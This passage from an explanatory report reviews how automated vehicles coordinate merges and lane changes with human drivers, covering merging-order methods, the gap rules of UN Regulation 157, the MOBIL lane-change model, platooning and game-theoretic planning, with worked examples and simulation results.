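A second approach projects the ramp onto the main lane. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HCOMC*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Uno, Sakaguchi and Tsugawa. The controller places a virtual copy of the ramp car in the main lane, at the same distance from the merge point. The motorway CAV behind the copy follows it as it would a real car, so a gap is ready when the ramp car arrives. This approach also takes little computation, since it turns a merge into ordinary car-following.

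Projection compares distances, which is a weakness when traffic on the two roads moves at very different speeds. Suppose a ramp car is 200 metres from the merge point at 60 km/h and a motorway car is 250 metres away at 100 km/h. Projection puts the ramp car first because it is closer. But at their current speeds the motorway car would arrive in 9 seconds and the ramp car in 12, so the motorway car would slow down for a vehicle it could have passed well before the merge.

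The third approach is to search for the best order. If cars cannot overtake on their own road, three cars on the motorway and three on the ramp can merge in 20 orders. With ten on each road, there are 184,756, and the computer must work out arrival times for each one it considers. Wang, Deng and colleagues note that solving for the order and the trajectories together is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of cars grows. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Optimisation Model of Ramp Merging Sequences and Trajectories in Mixed Traffic*, put the practical limit at about 20 vehicles. Most usable methods therefore consider fewer orders, for instance by treating a string of cars as one unit or by looking at only a few gaps.

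### Three cars at a merge point

A small example shows how much the merging order matters. Automated car A is on the motorway with human driver H behind it, and automated car R is on the ramp. If none of them adjusted for the others, A would reach the merge point at 10.0 seconds, R at 10.5 and H at 11.5. An automated car must pass at least 1.0 second after another automated car and at least 1.5 seconds after a human driver. A human driver needs a gap of 1.8 seconds behind any car. H cannot overtake A, so there are three possible orders.

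| Order | A passes at | R passes at | H passes at | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, H | 10.0 s | 11.0 s | 12.8 s | 1.8 s |
| A, H, R | 10.0 s | 13.3 s | 11.8 s | 3.1 s |
| R, A, H | 11.5 s | 10.5 s | 13.3 s | 3.3 s |

A, R, H is clearly the best order in theory. However, it requires H to arrive 1.3 seconds later than planned, and H has received no message. If H carries on and arrives at 11.5 seconds, it will be only half a second behind R. At 100 km/h, that leaves a gap of 9 metres between the cars, assuming each is five metres long. R cannot solve this by going earlier, because A is in the way. R needs a gap of 2.8 seconds between A and H, but the gap is only 1.5 seconds.

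R can resolve this by dropping behind H and merging at 13.0 seconds, two seconds after its original slot. The later R finds out, the harder it must brake and the more slowly it enters. If R is travelling at 100 km/h and gives up its original slot six seconds ahead, steady braking at 1.7 m/s² brings it to the merge point at the right time, at 50 km/h. If it gives up the slot only three seconds ahead, it must brake at 4.4 m/s² and enters at 20 km/h, slow enough to start a braking wave.

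Trying the better order first does not add to R's delay, because if H is not going to slow down, R ends up behind H at 13.0 seconds either way. But waiting too long for H to slow is dangerous, so the plan needs a deadline, and R must give up the slot if H has not started to slow by then.

### Predictions, margins and fallbacks

An arrival time in the plan is a command for a CAV but only a prediction for a human driver. The simplest way to make that prediction is to assume the driver will hold the current speed. A driver 200 metres away at 25 m/s should then arrive in 8 seconds. If the driver slows to 22 m/s, they will arrive 1.1 seconds later, a delay longer than the separation between two automated cars in the example. At 50 metres, the same change of speed delays the arrival by less than 0.3 seconds. The prediction gets better as the car approaches, but by then the CAVs have little road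 left in which to adjust.

Better models of human drivers help somewhat. *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Le et al., 2023) predicts human driving with Newell's car-following model, in which a driver repeats the movements of the car ahead a moment later and a little further back. Drivers may not follow this model, so a barrier-function filter checks each CAV's planned acceleration and changes it as little as possible to prevent a conflict. But the filter controls only the CAV, so it cannot stop a human driver from closing up behind a CAV that has just merged.

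Another precaution is to leave a wider margin. In the example, a CAV merging between two human drivers needs a 3.3-second gap. If each driver could be half a second early or late, it needs 4.3 seconds, and dense traffic has few gaps that long. *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* warns that methods that ignore how people drive can make CAVs so cautious that traffic flows less well.

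A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) can leave a smaller margin around a human driver if it keeps re-planning. *Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (2023) uses model predictive control for a CAV on a motorway that meets a human driver coming from the ramp. The CAV plans its acceleration over a short period, carries out the first step, observes what the driver did and plans again. Other researchers use game theory or machine learning to anticipate how a driver will react. *Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (2022), a review, found that the mixed-traffic strategies it covered dealt mostly with one ramp vehicle and its direct neighbours. In a longer queue, one driver's hesitation can disrupt the planned merging slots of every vehicle behind.

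An automated car can also choose a merging order that does not depend on the human driver. *Optimal Merging Control of an Autonomous Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Sabouni and Cassandras, 2022) studies a single automated car among human drivers and derives conditions under which its best position is ahead of the whole group or behind it. In those cases the automated car does not have to interact with the drivers, and the result needs no assumptions about how people drive.

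*Merging control in mixed traffic with safety guarantees* (Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to any mix of vehicles. The coordinator first orders the cars by distance from the merge point. It then looks for "safe" sequences, in which no CAV merges directly ahead of a human driver who is within a threshold distance. In the three-car example, this rules out A, R, H and leaves the other two orders. The coordinator repeats the process at every time step until the cars are too close to the merge point to be reordered.

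In simulation, this rule did better than ordering by distance alone at every penetration rate tested, even though its caution might be expected to add delay. Sabouni and colleagues attribute this to the grouping of CAVs, which leaves fewer vehicles having to brake or accelerate hard near the merge point. However, few CAVs can be grouped when they are rare in traffic.

### Slowing the driver behind

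The order R, A, H has an advantage that its total delay does not show. H is directly behind A, so if A slows down, H has to slow down too, whether or not H knows about the merge. Choi, Shin and Seo (2025), in *Cooperative Merging in Mixed Traffic Based on Strategic Influence*, built a full strategy on this effect at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology (GIST) in South Korea. A coordinator works as follows:

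1. It estimates when every car will reach the merge point. For human drivers it assumes constant speed, and it delays any car that would otherwise get too close to the one ahead.
2. It finds neighbouring groups of CAVs on the two roads and picks out a CAV that has human drivers behind it and at least one CAV on the other road due to arrive later.
3. It works out what happens if this CAV keeps its place, if it lets one CAV from the other road go first, if it lets two go first, and so on.
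4. It adds up the squares of all the cars' delays, including those of human drivers, and chooses the option with the smallest sum.
5. It repeats the calculation whenever another vehicle enters the control zone.

In the three-car example, the method compares the orders A, H, R and R, A, H. It does not consider A, R, H, which would require H to make room for a car on the other road. R, A, H has a slightly larger total delay (3.3 seconds against 3.1) but a smaller sum of squared delays (5.49 against 7.93), because squaring counts one long wait more heavily than several short ones. The coordinator would therefore slow A down and let R in first.

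Each extra CAV on the other road adds only one option to the list, so the calculation is fast. In one 20-car run on a desktop computer, it took 0.08 milliseconds on average and 9 milliseconds at most. The trade-off is that the coordinator deals with the cars nearest the merge point first, so it may miss a better order for the whole group.

Choi and colleagues simulated the strategy in MATLAB, with a 200-metre control zone and human drivers who followed the IDM. In the first test, one CAV was on the main road and another was on the ramp, followed by two human drivers. When the coordinator could re-plan but could not deliberately slow a CAV, the main-road CAV had to wait until both human drivers had passed. When deliberate slowing was allowed, the main-road CAV went first, average delay fell by 16%, and total squared acceleration fell by 65%.

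The larger test used ten cars on each road. Choi and colleagues varied the penetration rate from 10% to 100% and the average time between arrivals from 0.5 to 2 seconds, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Their baseline was "static optimisation", which gives each CAV a fixed arrival time when it enters the zone. This is similar to Le and colleagues' method, but uses constant-speed predictions.

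The strategy reduced average delay most, by 31%, when 70% of cars were CAVs and a vehicle arrived every 2 seconds. That is 1,800 vehicles an hour across the two roads, below the merge point's capacity of 2,400 at the 1.5-second separation Choi and colleagues used. When vehicles arrived every 1.5 seconds, matching that capacity, the strategy beat the baseline only if more than 50% of cars were CAVs. Choi and colleagues estimate that it generally needs 30% to 50% of cars to be CAVs. When all cars are CAVs, it makes almost no difference, because there are no human drivers to work around.

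When there were few CAVs and vehicles arrived 1.5 seconds apart or closer, re-planning without deliberate slowing caused more delay than the static plan. The full strategy also involved more accelerating and braking than the static plan in most of the 20-car tests, though not in the four-car test.

The 31% is relative to another way of controlling CAVs, not to today's traffic. In the simulation, no messages were late or lost, and the human drivers always followed the same model.

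### Who bears the delay?

One objection to the strategy is that it delays a human driver to help someone else merge. In the three-car example, H loses 1.8 seconds with deliberate slowing and 0.3 seconds without it, while R gains 2.8 seconds. A has to average 83 km/h instead of 100 km/h over a 200-metre control zone to arrive 1.5 seconds late. H has not agreed to the delay and sees the car in front slow down for no apparent reason.

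The scoring gives human drivers some protection. The coordinator counts their delay exactly as it counts a CAV's, so it will not impose a long delay on a driver for a trivial gain elsewhere. The CAV that slows down also loses time, in this case 1.5 seconds. Any merge into a full lane takes room from somebody, and if R had to force its way in, H might have to brake much harder.

I don't think equal weights settle the matter, because

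 the outcome depends on them. If H's squared delay counted for more than about 1.8 times as much as a CAV's, the coordinator would leave A alone and make R wait. The choice of weight is a judgement about fairness, and first come, first served avoids having to make it. Choi and colleagues report average delay for all cars together, so their results do not show whether human drivers gained or lost.

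A driver who is slowed down can also change lanes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it to later work, in which they suggest giving each driver a probability of changing lanes. Drivers in their simulation could not do so because each road had only one lane. On a real motorway, H could pull out around A and pass the disturbance on to the next lane.

### Strings of cars behind a CAV

Zhu and colleagues also use CAVs to set the pace for the human drivers behind them. Their coordinator forms strings of up to five vehicles, each string led by a CAV, and gives slots to whole strings. It minimises the strings' total delay, where each string's delay is its assigned passing time minus the shortest possible one. It finds the best order using branch and bound, a search that discards a group of orders once it establishes that none can beat the best found so far. Zhu and colleagues consider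 this fast enough for up to five strings at a time, and the coordinator updates the order every two seconds.

The coordinator then projects the ramp string onto the main lane and adjusts speeds. The motorway car ahead accelerates, the one behind slows down, or both, depending on which gap is too short. As a fallback for late surprises, the merge moves to a second point further along if the CAV behind cannot open the gap by the first point, even with its hardest braking, or would have to drop below 40 km/h to do so.

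Zhu and colleagues tested this in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator that moves each vehicle individually by rules for following and changing lanes. They modelled a merge with a single main lane on Interstate 80 in California. The main road carried 1,792 vehicles an hour and the ramp between 704 and 1,104. The first row of the table gives the results without CAVs, and the other rows give the results with 20% CAVs.

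| Control | Average delay | Vehicles through in an hour | Stops per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only, no control | 185.3 s | 1,518 | 11.8 |
| Mixed traffic, no control | 169.2 s | 1,554 | 10.2 |
| First come, first served | 151.5 s | 1,598 | 9.7 |
| Optimised order, single vehicles | 104.6 s | 1,717 | 5.6 |
| Optimised order, strings of vehicles | 91.2 s | 1,723 | 4.4 |

By these figures, optimising the order of strings cut delay by 40% compared with first come, first served, and by 46% compared with uncontrolled mixed traffic. Most of the gain came from optimising the order rather than from using strings. Delay under the string method fell as the share of CAVs rose, to 76.2 seconds at 40% CAVs, 68.7 at 60% and 62.8 at 80%. The percentage cuts in delay are approximate, because the study's text and tables are not always consistent. Its abstract, for instance, gives a 25% cut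 when the share of CAVs is low to medium.

The delays are hard to apply to other roads because the simulated merge was overloaded. The two roads together sent at least 2,496 vehicles an hour towards one lane, and no method got more than 2,020 through. The queue must have grown throughout the simulated hour, so the average delay depends partly on when the simulation stopped. In such a merge, a modest rise in throughput greatly reduces delay. At 20% penetration, the string method let through 8% more vehicles than first come, first served.

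Zhu and colleagues did not test traffic in which fewer than 20% of vehicles are CAVs, where they expect too few CAVs to lead the strings. They assumed that vehicles arrive at even intervals and perform identically, and they warn that a sudden surge from the ramp could disrupt the plan.

### Searching for a gap, or moving over

Wang, Deng and colleagues search over gaps instead of complete merging orders. For each gap that a ramp CAV might use, they consider four options: the ramp car merges unaided, the car behind the gap slows down, the car ahead speeds up, or both cars help. Only CAVs can be asked to help. A quick check discards options that require impossible speeds or accelerations, and the method calculates full trajectories only for the rest.

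They tested it in SUMO, an open-source program that simulates individual vehicles, with demand of 1,400 to 2,200 vehicles an hour and CAVs making up 20% to 80% of traffic. They compared it with no control and with a simple feedback controller that corrected speeds as errors arose. With 60% CAVs and the heaviest traffic, average delay was 69% lower than with no control and 25% lower than with the feedback controller. Average speed was only 23% higher than with no control. The percentage for delay is larger because delay counts only the time lost compared with free-flowing traffic. With 20% CAVs and 2,200 vehicles an hour split evenly between the roads, total travel time fell by 12%. Each run lasted only three minutes, which is too short to show how a long queue would develop.

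If the motorway has a second lane, a CAV can make room for a merging vehicle by moving into it. Wang, Wang and colleagues simulated six vehicles around a merge and compared their method with first come, first served. In one case, 90% of vehicles were CAVs and cars in the second lane were further apart, at 7 seconds. The motorway CAV changed lane, and traffic settled 11.8 seconds after the merge began, instead of 26.1 under first come, first served. Fuel use rose by 3%. The gain was smaller when the CAV stayed in its lane and adjusted its speed. With 30% CAVs, the settling time fell from 20.4 to 18.8 seconds. Cars in the merging lane were 5 seconds apart in all of these cases, or about 720 vehicles an hour, so the results are weak evidence for how the method would work in a full lane.

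## How do vehicles make room for a lane change, and when is a gap safe?

A CAV that moves over for a ramp car needs a gap in the next lane. How much it may inconvenience traffic there depends on why it is changing lane. A mandatory lane change, made to reach an exit or get round a closed lane, has a deadline, and a car that misses it may end up stationary at the end of its lane. A discretionary lane change is made to gain speed, usually by passing a slower vehicle, and a driver who gives it up loses only a few seconds. The TU Delft lecture *Lateral driving behaviour* adds the courtesy lane change, in which a driver moves over to help someone else.

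### How large a gap is enough

Suppose car A wants to move left into the gap between car L in front and car B behind. A has to judge the distance to both, and the speed differences matter as much as the distances. A common form of the rule is:

rear gap ≥ v_A × T + (v_B − v_A) × t + (v_B − v_A)² / 2b

front gap ≥ v_L × T + (v_A − v_L) × t + (v_A − v_L)² / 2b

Here v is each car's speed, T is the time gap that should remain once the speeds match, t is the delay before the faster car starts to brake, and b is how hard it brakes. The three terms are, in order, the distance left at the end, the distance lost during the delay, and the distance lost while braking. If the rear car is no faster than the one in front, the gap only has to equal the rear car's speed times T.

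UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, includes a rule of this kind for the rear gap. It was issued by UNECE, the United Nations commission responsible for vehicle regulations. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, write the rule as the first formula above, with T = 1 second, t = 0.4 seconds and b = 3 m/s². At 25 m/s (90 km/h), A needs 25 metres behind it when B is equally fast, 31 metres when B is 5 m/s faster and 69 metres when B is 15 m/s faster.

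The 0.4-second delay applies only if A has already been drifting towards the lane marking for a second with B in full view. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. If A detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that a car is approaching just beyond the range of its sensors, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A car travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h therefore needs a clear view of at least 81 metres behind it.

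The regulation also sets looser limits for urgent lane changes. In an ordinary lane change, A should try not to make B brake at all, particularly if A is only overtaking. If A is pulling over because its driver has not responded to a request to take control, B may have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and half a second of clearance is enough when A is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the amendment that first permitted lane changes took effect in January 2023.

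Mattas and colleagues examined 7,832 lane changes by human drivers, filmed by drones on German motorways, and found that the rear gap was smaller than an automated car would have needed in 43% of them. When density exceeded 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, traffic flow was lower on the stretches where more than half of the lane changes had rear gaps this small. The hasty lane changes may have caused the congestion there or resulted from it.

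Mattas and colleagues found in simulation that automated cars programmed to require larger gaps made about as many lane changes as before, while average speed in congested traffic rose, even when only 20% of vehicles followed the rule. Cars waiting for larger gaps could easily get stuck behind lorries, but fewer abrupt cut-ins made traffic smoother and the gaps larger. The simulation covered 434 metres of motorway and discretionary lane changes only, so it does not show what happens when a car that needs a larger gap has to leave at the next exit.

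In a full lane, the gaps are too small for a comfortable lane change. At 25 m/s with 1.8-second headways, the fronts of successive cars are 45 metres apart, and 5-metre cars leave gaps of 40 metres. If the car changing lanes (A) is to have 1.2 seconds clear ahead and behind, it needs 30 metres on each side plus its own length, or 65 metres. One or both of the cars bordering the gap must therefore widen it by 25 metres.

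### Weighing the cost to other drivers

A gap can be safe to enter and still not be worth entering. The usual way to model that choice is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. MOBIL uses a car-following model, such as the IDM, to predict how hard each car would accelerate or brake with and without the lane change. It then applies two tests:

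ã_B > −b_safe

(ã_A − a_A) + p × [(ã_B − a_B) + (ã_O − a_O)] > Δa

A tilde marks an acceleration after the lane change, and O is the car behind A in the old lane. The first test rejects any change that would make B brake harder than b_safe. The second adds up what A gains and what the two followers gain or lose, and requires the total to exceed a small threshold Δa so that A does not switch lanes for a trivial advantage.

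The politeness factor p sets how much weight A gives to other drivers. At p = 0, A considers only itself once the safety test is met. At p = 1, A gives a follower's braking the same weight as its own. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) notes that a negative value produces aggressive driving. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains that politeness can also lead a slow driver to move over for a "pushy" one behind, because the faster driver's gain counts in the slow driver's decision.

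Suppose A is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a slower lorry, and no vehicle is close behind A. The accelerations in the table, in m/s², are calculated using the IDM with the earlier illustrative values, except that T is 1.24 seconds, which makes 40 metres the steady gap at this speed. A enters the middle of the gap in the target lane, and the threshold is 0.2 m/s².

| Lorry's speed | Gap in the next lane | Change for A | Change for B | Total at p = 0 | Total at p = 0.5 |
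|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m/s | 40 m | −1.04 | −2.89 | −1.04 | −2.48 |
| 22 m/s | 65 m | +1.32 | −0.96 | +1.32 | +0.84 |
| 23 m/s | 65 m | +0.57 | −0.96 | +0.57 | +0.09 |

With the 40-metre gap, even a selfish driver stays in lane, because A would have to brake harder behind L than behind the lorry. With a 65-metre gap, the change is worthwhile if the lorry is travelling at 22 m/s. If the lorry is travelling at 23 m/s, a selfish driver still changes lane, but a driver with p = 0.5 does not.

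For a mandatory change, a modeller can add a bonus to A's side that grows as the exit approaches, while keeping the safety test. Choosing p is harder, because a camera records that a driver changed lane but not why, and lane changes are fairly rare. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which also uses the German drone recordings, takes its MOBIL values from earlier literature for this reason. The politeness of simulated drivers is therefore often an assumption, and it can affect how much benefit a study finds from cooperation.

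### A cooperative lane change, step by step

If A and B are both CAVs, B can open the missing 25 metres before A moves.

1. **Find the partner.** A needs the car directly behind the gap, so it has to work out which of the cars its sensors detect is sending B's messages. Satellite positions can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres, so one system compares reported positions and speeds with radar measurements until they have matched many times in a row, which took 4.5 seconds on average in simulation.
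2. **Agree.** The two cars exchange a request, an acceptance and a confirmation, and give up if they have not finished within a second.
3. **Open the gap.** B slows from 25 to 20 m/s over five seconds and returns to 25 m/s over the next five. It averages 2.5 m/s less than the rest for 10 seconds and drops back 25 metres, without ever braking harder than 1 m/s².
4. **Check.** A measures both gaps and both speeds with its own sensors. It also checks that nobody is about to enter the same space from the far side.
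5. **Move.** Vissim, the simulator used in one of the ramp studies, allows three seconds for a lane change by default, according to PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing*. A covers 75 metres in that time.
6. **Settle the gaps.** A drops back slightly from L, and B adjusts to its normal distance behind A. If A has left B short of room, UN Regulation 157 bars A from braking harder for at least two seconds, except for reasons such as an imminent collision.

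The whole sequence takes about 18.5 seconds, or 460 metres of road at 25 m/s, so a car that needs an exit has to start well before it. In the 15.5 seconds before it can change lanes, A also gets 46 metres closer to a lorry travelling at 22 m/s ahead of it. To be 40 metres behind the lorry when the gap is ready, A has to start looking for a partner when it is almost 90 metres away, or slow down while it waits.

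### What the cars behind lose

The lane change sets traffic back by more than B's 25 metres. As at a merge, the entering car puts B and each car behind it a full headway further back, here 45 metres or 1.8 seconds, until a spare gap absorbs the difference.

This gives a rough test of whether the change is worthwhile. If A passes a lorry travelling at 22 m/s, it saves about 5.5 seconds over the next kilometre. If three cars lose 1.8 seconds each, their total delay roughly equals A's saving, and with four or more cars it exceeds it. The net result is better if cars are queuing behind A in the old lane, because they can all move up. It is also better if B can follow A under CACC. With a 0.6-second gap between them, B ends up only 20 metres further back than before, and each car behind loses 0.8 seconds. In a mandatory change, A may otherwise have to stop at the end of a closed lane, so a much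 longer delay to the followers can be justified.

These calculations hold only if B's slowdown does not grow as it travels back through the traffic. If each driver loses 5% more speed than the one ahead, B's 5 m/s drop in speed becomes 8 m/s after ten cars and 25 m/s after 33, at which point traffic stops. With 20 seconds' notice instead of ten, B could open the same gap by slowing only 2.5 m/s, and the next 33 cars would slow by at most half as much as before. Mattas and colleagues reproduce a drone recording in which a single car cuts in, the driver behind starts to brake before the car has finished moving over, and the slowdown spreads back along the lane as a wave.

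MOBIL leaves out most of this disruption. It includes the immediate effect on one follower in each lane, but not the effect on cars further back. If a CAV applies MOBIL only after B has slowed to open the gap, the calculation also leaves out that slowing. It seems better to apply a test like this before sending the request, and to include an estimate of how many cars will have to slow down.

### When the driver behind is human

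If B is a human-driven vehicle, A can use its turn signal, but the driver may either make room or close the gap, so A has to judge the gap by its actual size. If L is a CAV, it could move forward to enlarge the gap, though there is no room to do so in a full lane. A would do better to use the gap in front of L, since L can open that gap itself.

At a penetration rate of 10%, one gap in ten has a CAV behind it, and these gaps are 450 metres apart on average. Once A has slowed to the lorry's 22 m/s, the next lane moves past it at only 3 m/s, so a suitable gap arrives about every 150 seconds, during which A travels 3.3 kilometres. That wait is often too long to be useful for overtaking, and a driver who needs the next exit may miss it. Cooperation therefore helps with lane changes only occasionally at this penetration rate, and a CAV still has to be able to change lanes without it.

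A human driver can also take the gap that B has opened for A. If a 5-metre car enters the middle of the 65 metres, it leaves 30 metres in front of B. B would need another 14 seconds at 2.5 m/s below the speed of the lane to restore a 65-metre gap, and the cars behind would be delayed by two extra vehicles instead of one. The cars need to limit how often B tries again. They can also make a cut-in less likely by opening the gap only when A is beside it with its turn signal on.

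It is more dangerous when another driver enters the same space from the far side at the same moment as A. UNECE requires an automated car to assess whether other vehicles are about to move into that space, for instance from their turn signals and movements. If the conflict appears after A has started to move, A may steer back, provided its old lane is still free.

### Changing lanes to find a partner

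A CAV may also change lanes to find a car it can follow under CACC. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, University of Virginia and Toyota, 2025) combines these lane changes with CACCu, a version of CACC that can follow a car with no radio by using messages from the car in front of it. CACCu estimates how the driver in between will react to a speed change and starts to adjust before that driver does.

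Mu and colleagues add two conditions to the MOBIL lane-change model. A CAV considers moving only if the car ahead has no radio and the car it would follow in the next lane has one. It also takes into account how many connected cars are in line there, so that it can join a longer platoon.

The study used 100 simulations of 20 minutes with 100 vehicles each, based on recordings of uncongested traffic on US-101 in Los Angeles. Half of the connected vehicles were CAVs, and half were human-driven cars with radios. The baseline was automated cars with ACC alone. With 10% of vehicles connected, CAVs spent 9.5% of their time following cooperatively if they had only ordinary CACC, and 18.2% with CACCu. These figures are close to the chance that the car ahead has a radio (10%) and the chance that at least one of the next two cars has one (19%).

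Lane changing had a much larger effect, raising cooperative following from under 10% to about 35% when only 6% of vehicles were connected. This is presumably because a CAV that finds a partner can stay behind it. CACCu alone reduced the CAVs' fuel use by up to 7% compared with ordinary CACC. The gain in smoothness is less clear, because the abstract reports an 11% fall in acceleration while the results section reports a 36.8% gain in comfort.

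The CAVs themselves got most of these benefits. The extra lane changes had little effect on overall traffic when fewer than 60% of vehicles were connected, and may have disrupted it above that share. The disruption to other drivers could also be greater than in the simulation, where human drivers never changed lanes, CAVs did not cooperate during their own lane changes, and traffic was not congested. In a full lane, each CAV that moved over to find a partner would delay each car behind it by up to 1.8 seconds.

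### A work zone in simulation

Florida International University's *Application of Digital Twins for Testing Connectivity, Automation, and Cooperation Applications* (2026) examines a mandatory lane change, in which an automated car must move into the next lane because a work zone blocks the right-hand lane about 640 metres from the start of the road. The study runs two programs together as a co-simulation, with CARLA simulating the automated cars and their controls and SUMO simulating the human-driven traffic.

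In the baseline, the car merges into human traffic without help. In the other cases, it joins a platoon of CAVs in the middle, at the rear or at the front, using the standard rules of OpenCDA, an open-source package. When it joins in the middle, the platoon opens a gap for it. The table gives average results at two levels of demand, which is measured in vehicles per hour per lane. The last column gives the share of vehicles upstream that slowed down and then sped up again.

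| Demand | Where the car merged | Time to change lane | Hardest braking by the car behind | Vehicles disturbed upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human traffic, no help | 2.8 s | 1.0 m/s² | 5% |
| 1,000 | Middle of platoon | 2.7 s | 1.8 m/s² | 53% |
| 1,000 | Rear of platoon | 1.4 s | 4.9 m/s² | 33% |
| 1,000 | Front of platoon | 2.5 s | 0.3 m/s² | 13% |
| 2,200 | Human traffic, no help | 4.7 s | 2.7 m/s² | 56% |
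| 2,200 | Middle of platoon | 3.1 s | 0.3 m/s² | 44% |
| 2,200 | Rear of platoon | 5.1 s | 0.8 m/s² | 68% |
| 2,200 | Front of platoon | 3.9 s | 2.6 m/s² | 78% |

In heavy traffic, moving at about 30 km/h, joining the middle of a platoon worked best. The car behind hardly had to brake, and the merge disturbed fewer vehicles upstream than in the baseline. In light traffic, where the car could already find a large gap without help, all three ways of joining a platoon disturbed more vehicles than merging alone.

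The worst result came when an automated car joined the rear of the platoon in light traffic. The platoon had coordinated with the joining car, but the plan did nothing to protect the human driver behind, who had received no message. The automated car slowed to 47 km/h while it changed lane, and the driver behind braked at 4.9 m/s². UN Regulation 157 would normally forbid the automated car from making that driver brake harder than 3 m/s².

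The Florida International University study also warns of times to collision of about 0.9 seconds when the car joined the middle or front in light traffic. The formula divides the gap by the rear car's full speed, so it gives the time to impact if the car in front stopped instantly. When the car joined the middle, the car behind was on average less than 1 m/s faster, with a gap of about 14 metres. A crash was therefore not imminent, but there was little margin for a late message or sudden braking. The study recommends minimum time gaps to the cars both in front and behind.

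The comparison can't isolate the effect of cooperation, because the baseline car entered human traffic while the others entered or joined a platoon. The lane-change time covers only the sideways movement, so it does not show whether cooperation shortened the wait for a gap. The results are also specific to OpenCDA's fairly simple rules, with fixed distance thresholds and little prediction of what other drivers will do.

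### Giving CAVs their own lane

A road authority could instead reserve a lane for CAVs, so they would find partners without searching. The lane wastes road space if too few vehicles can use it. On a four-lane road carrying 6,500 vehicles an hour, of which 10% are CAVs, a reserved lane would carry at most 650. Each of the other three would carry 1,950, compared with 1,625 if traffic were spread evenly across all four.

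*Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Zhong, Lee and Zhao, 2021) cites earlier work that advises against reserving a lane for connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) when they make up less than about 30% of traffic. In its own simulation of a congested four-lane road, one reserved lane let more vehicles through than mixed traffic once the CAV share reached 50%. By 70% the advantage had almost gone, with 9,700 vehicles an hour using one reserved lane and about 9,600 in mixed traffic. Two reserved lanes were under-used until the CAV share reached 70%.

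CAVs still have to change lanes to reach a reserved lane, and Zhong and colleagues warn that this adds weaving across the other lanes. A ramp that leads directly into the reserved lane avoids some of this weaving. Ma, Leslie and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of a Freeway Bundled Connected Automated Vehicle Application*, tested such a merge with five vehicles on the I-95 Express Lanes in Virginia. A roadside unit held the ramp car until it could join behind the last vehicle of a passing platoon, so no car in the platoon had to open a gap.

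## How can automated cars plan around human drivers, and how do those drivers respond?

In the I-95 test, the ramp car waited so that no car in the platoon had to open a gap. A manufacturer can program a CAV to accept such a delay for the benefit of traffic as a whole, but human drivers will do what suits them. Fang and colleagues cite work in which planning for the system alone led to 5% more accidents in mixed traffic, because drivers would not give up their own preferences. Fang's group instead looks for plans that every driver has a reason to follow.

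### A plan that nobody gains by breaking

The method comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the plan for a junction is an equilibrium, no driver gains by being the only one to depart from it, so the plan should hold without enforcement.

Equilibria are often hard to find, but potential games are an exception. A potential game has a single score for the whole system, and any change of action that improves one player's result also raises that score. When the score is at its maximum, no player can do better by changing only their own action, so a computer can find an equilibrium by maximising the score.

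Suppose cars A and B are approaching the same crossing point. A loses 1 point if it gives way, and B loses 3 points if it does. If exactly one of them gives way, they pass well apart, and each gains 5 points. The score adds both cars' losses and counts the shared 5-point gain once.

| Outcome | Result for A | Result for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives way | 4 | 5 | 4 |
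| B gives way | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both give way | −1 | −3 | −4 |

If A is due to give way but drives on, its own result and the score both fall by 4 points. Whenever only one car changes its action, its result and the score change by the same amount. The score is highest when A gives way, and neither car can then improve its result by changing only its own action.

A and B still have conflicting interests, because A would get 5 points instead of 4 if B gave way. That outcome is also an equilibrium, but it has a lower score. Maximising the score therefore selects the outcome in which A gives way, since A loses less by doing so than B would. A cannot improve its own result by acting alone.

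### Weights for cars and for drivers

In the Tongji method, each car's own terms reward progress towards its destination and penalise hard acceleration and braking. The shared term is the difference between two cars' arrival times at the point where their paths cross. If one car is 30 metres from that point and travelling at 10 m/s, it will arrive in 3 seconds. If the other is 40 metres away and travelling at 8 m/s, it will arrive in 5 seconds, so the shared term is 2 seconds. The planner adds up these terms over the next eight time steps, counting each step 10% less than the one before.

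Fang and colleagues then give each car a weight, because a car in the middle of a junction affects the others more than one that is leaving. They use the Shapley value, which is the change in the score when a car joins a group of the other cars, averaged over every possible group. If each term in the score belongs to one car or to a pair, a car's value is its own terms plus half of each term it shares. When A gives way in the example, A's value is −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and B's is 2.5. A car that has left the junction adds nothing to any group, so its value is zero.

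Another pair of weights describes each human driver. The weight on the driver's own terms is high for an aggressive driver, and the weight on the shared terms is high for a cautious one. The planner predicts what the driver will do, compares the prediction with what the driver does, adjusts both weights to reduce the difference, and then plans again.

These weights are needed because the equilibrium depends on what drivers care about. If A is a human driver in a hurry who values a safe separation at a tenth of the usual amount, giving way is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points to A and driving on is worth 0, so A will drive on.

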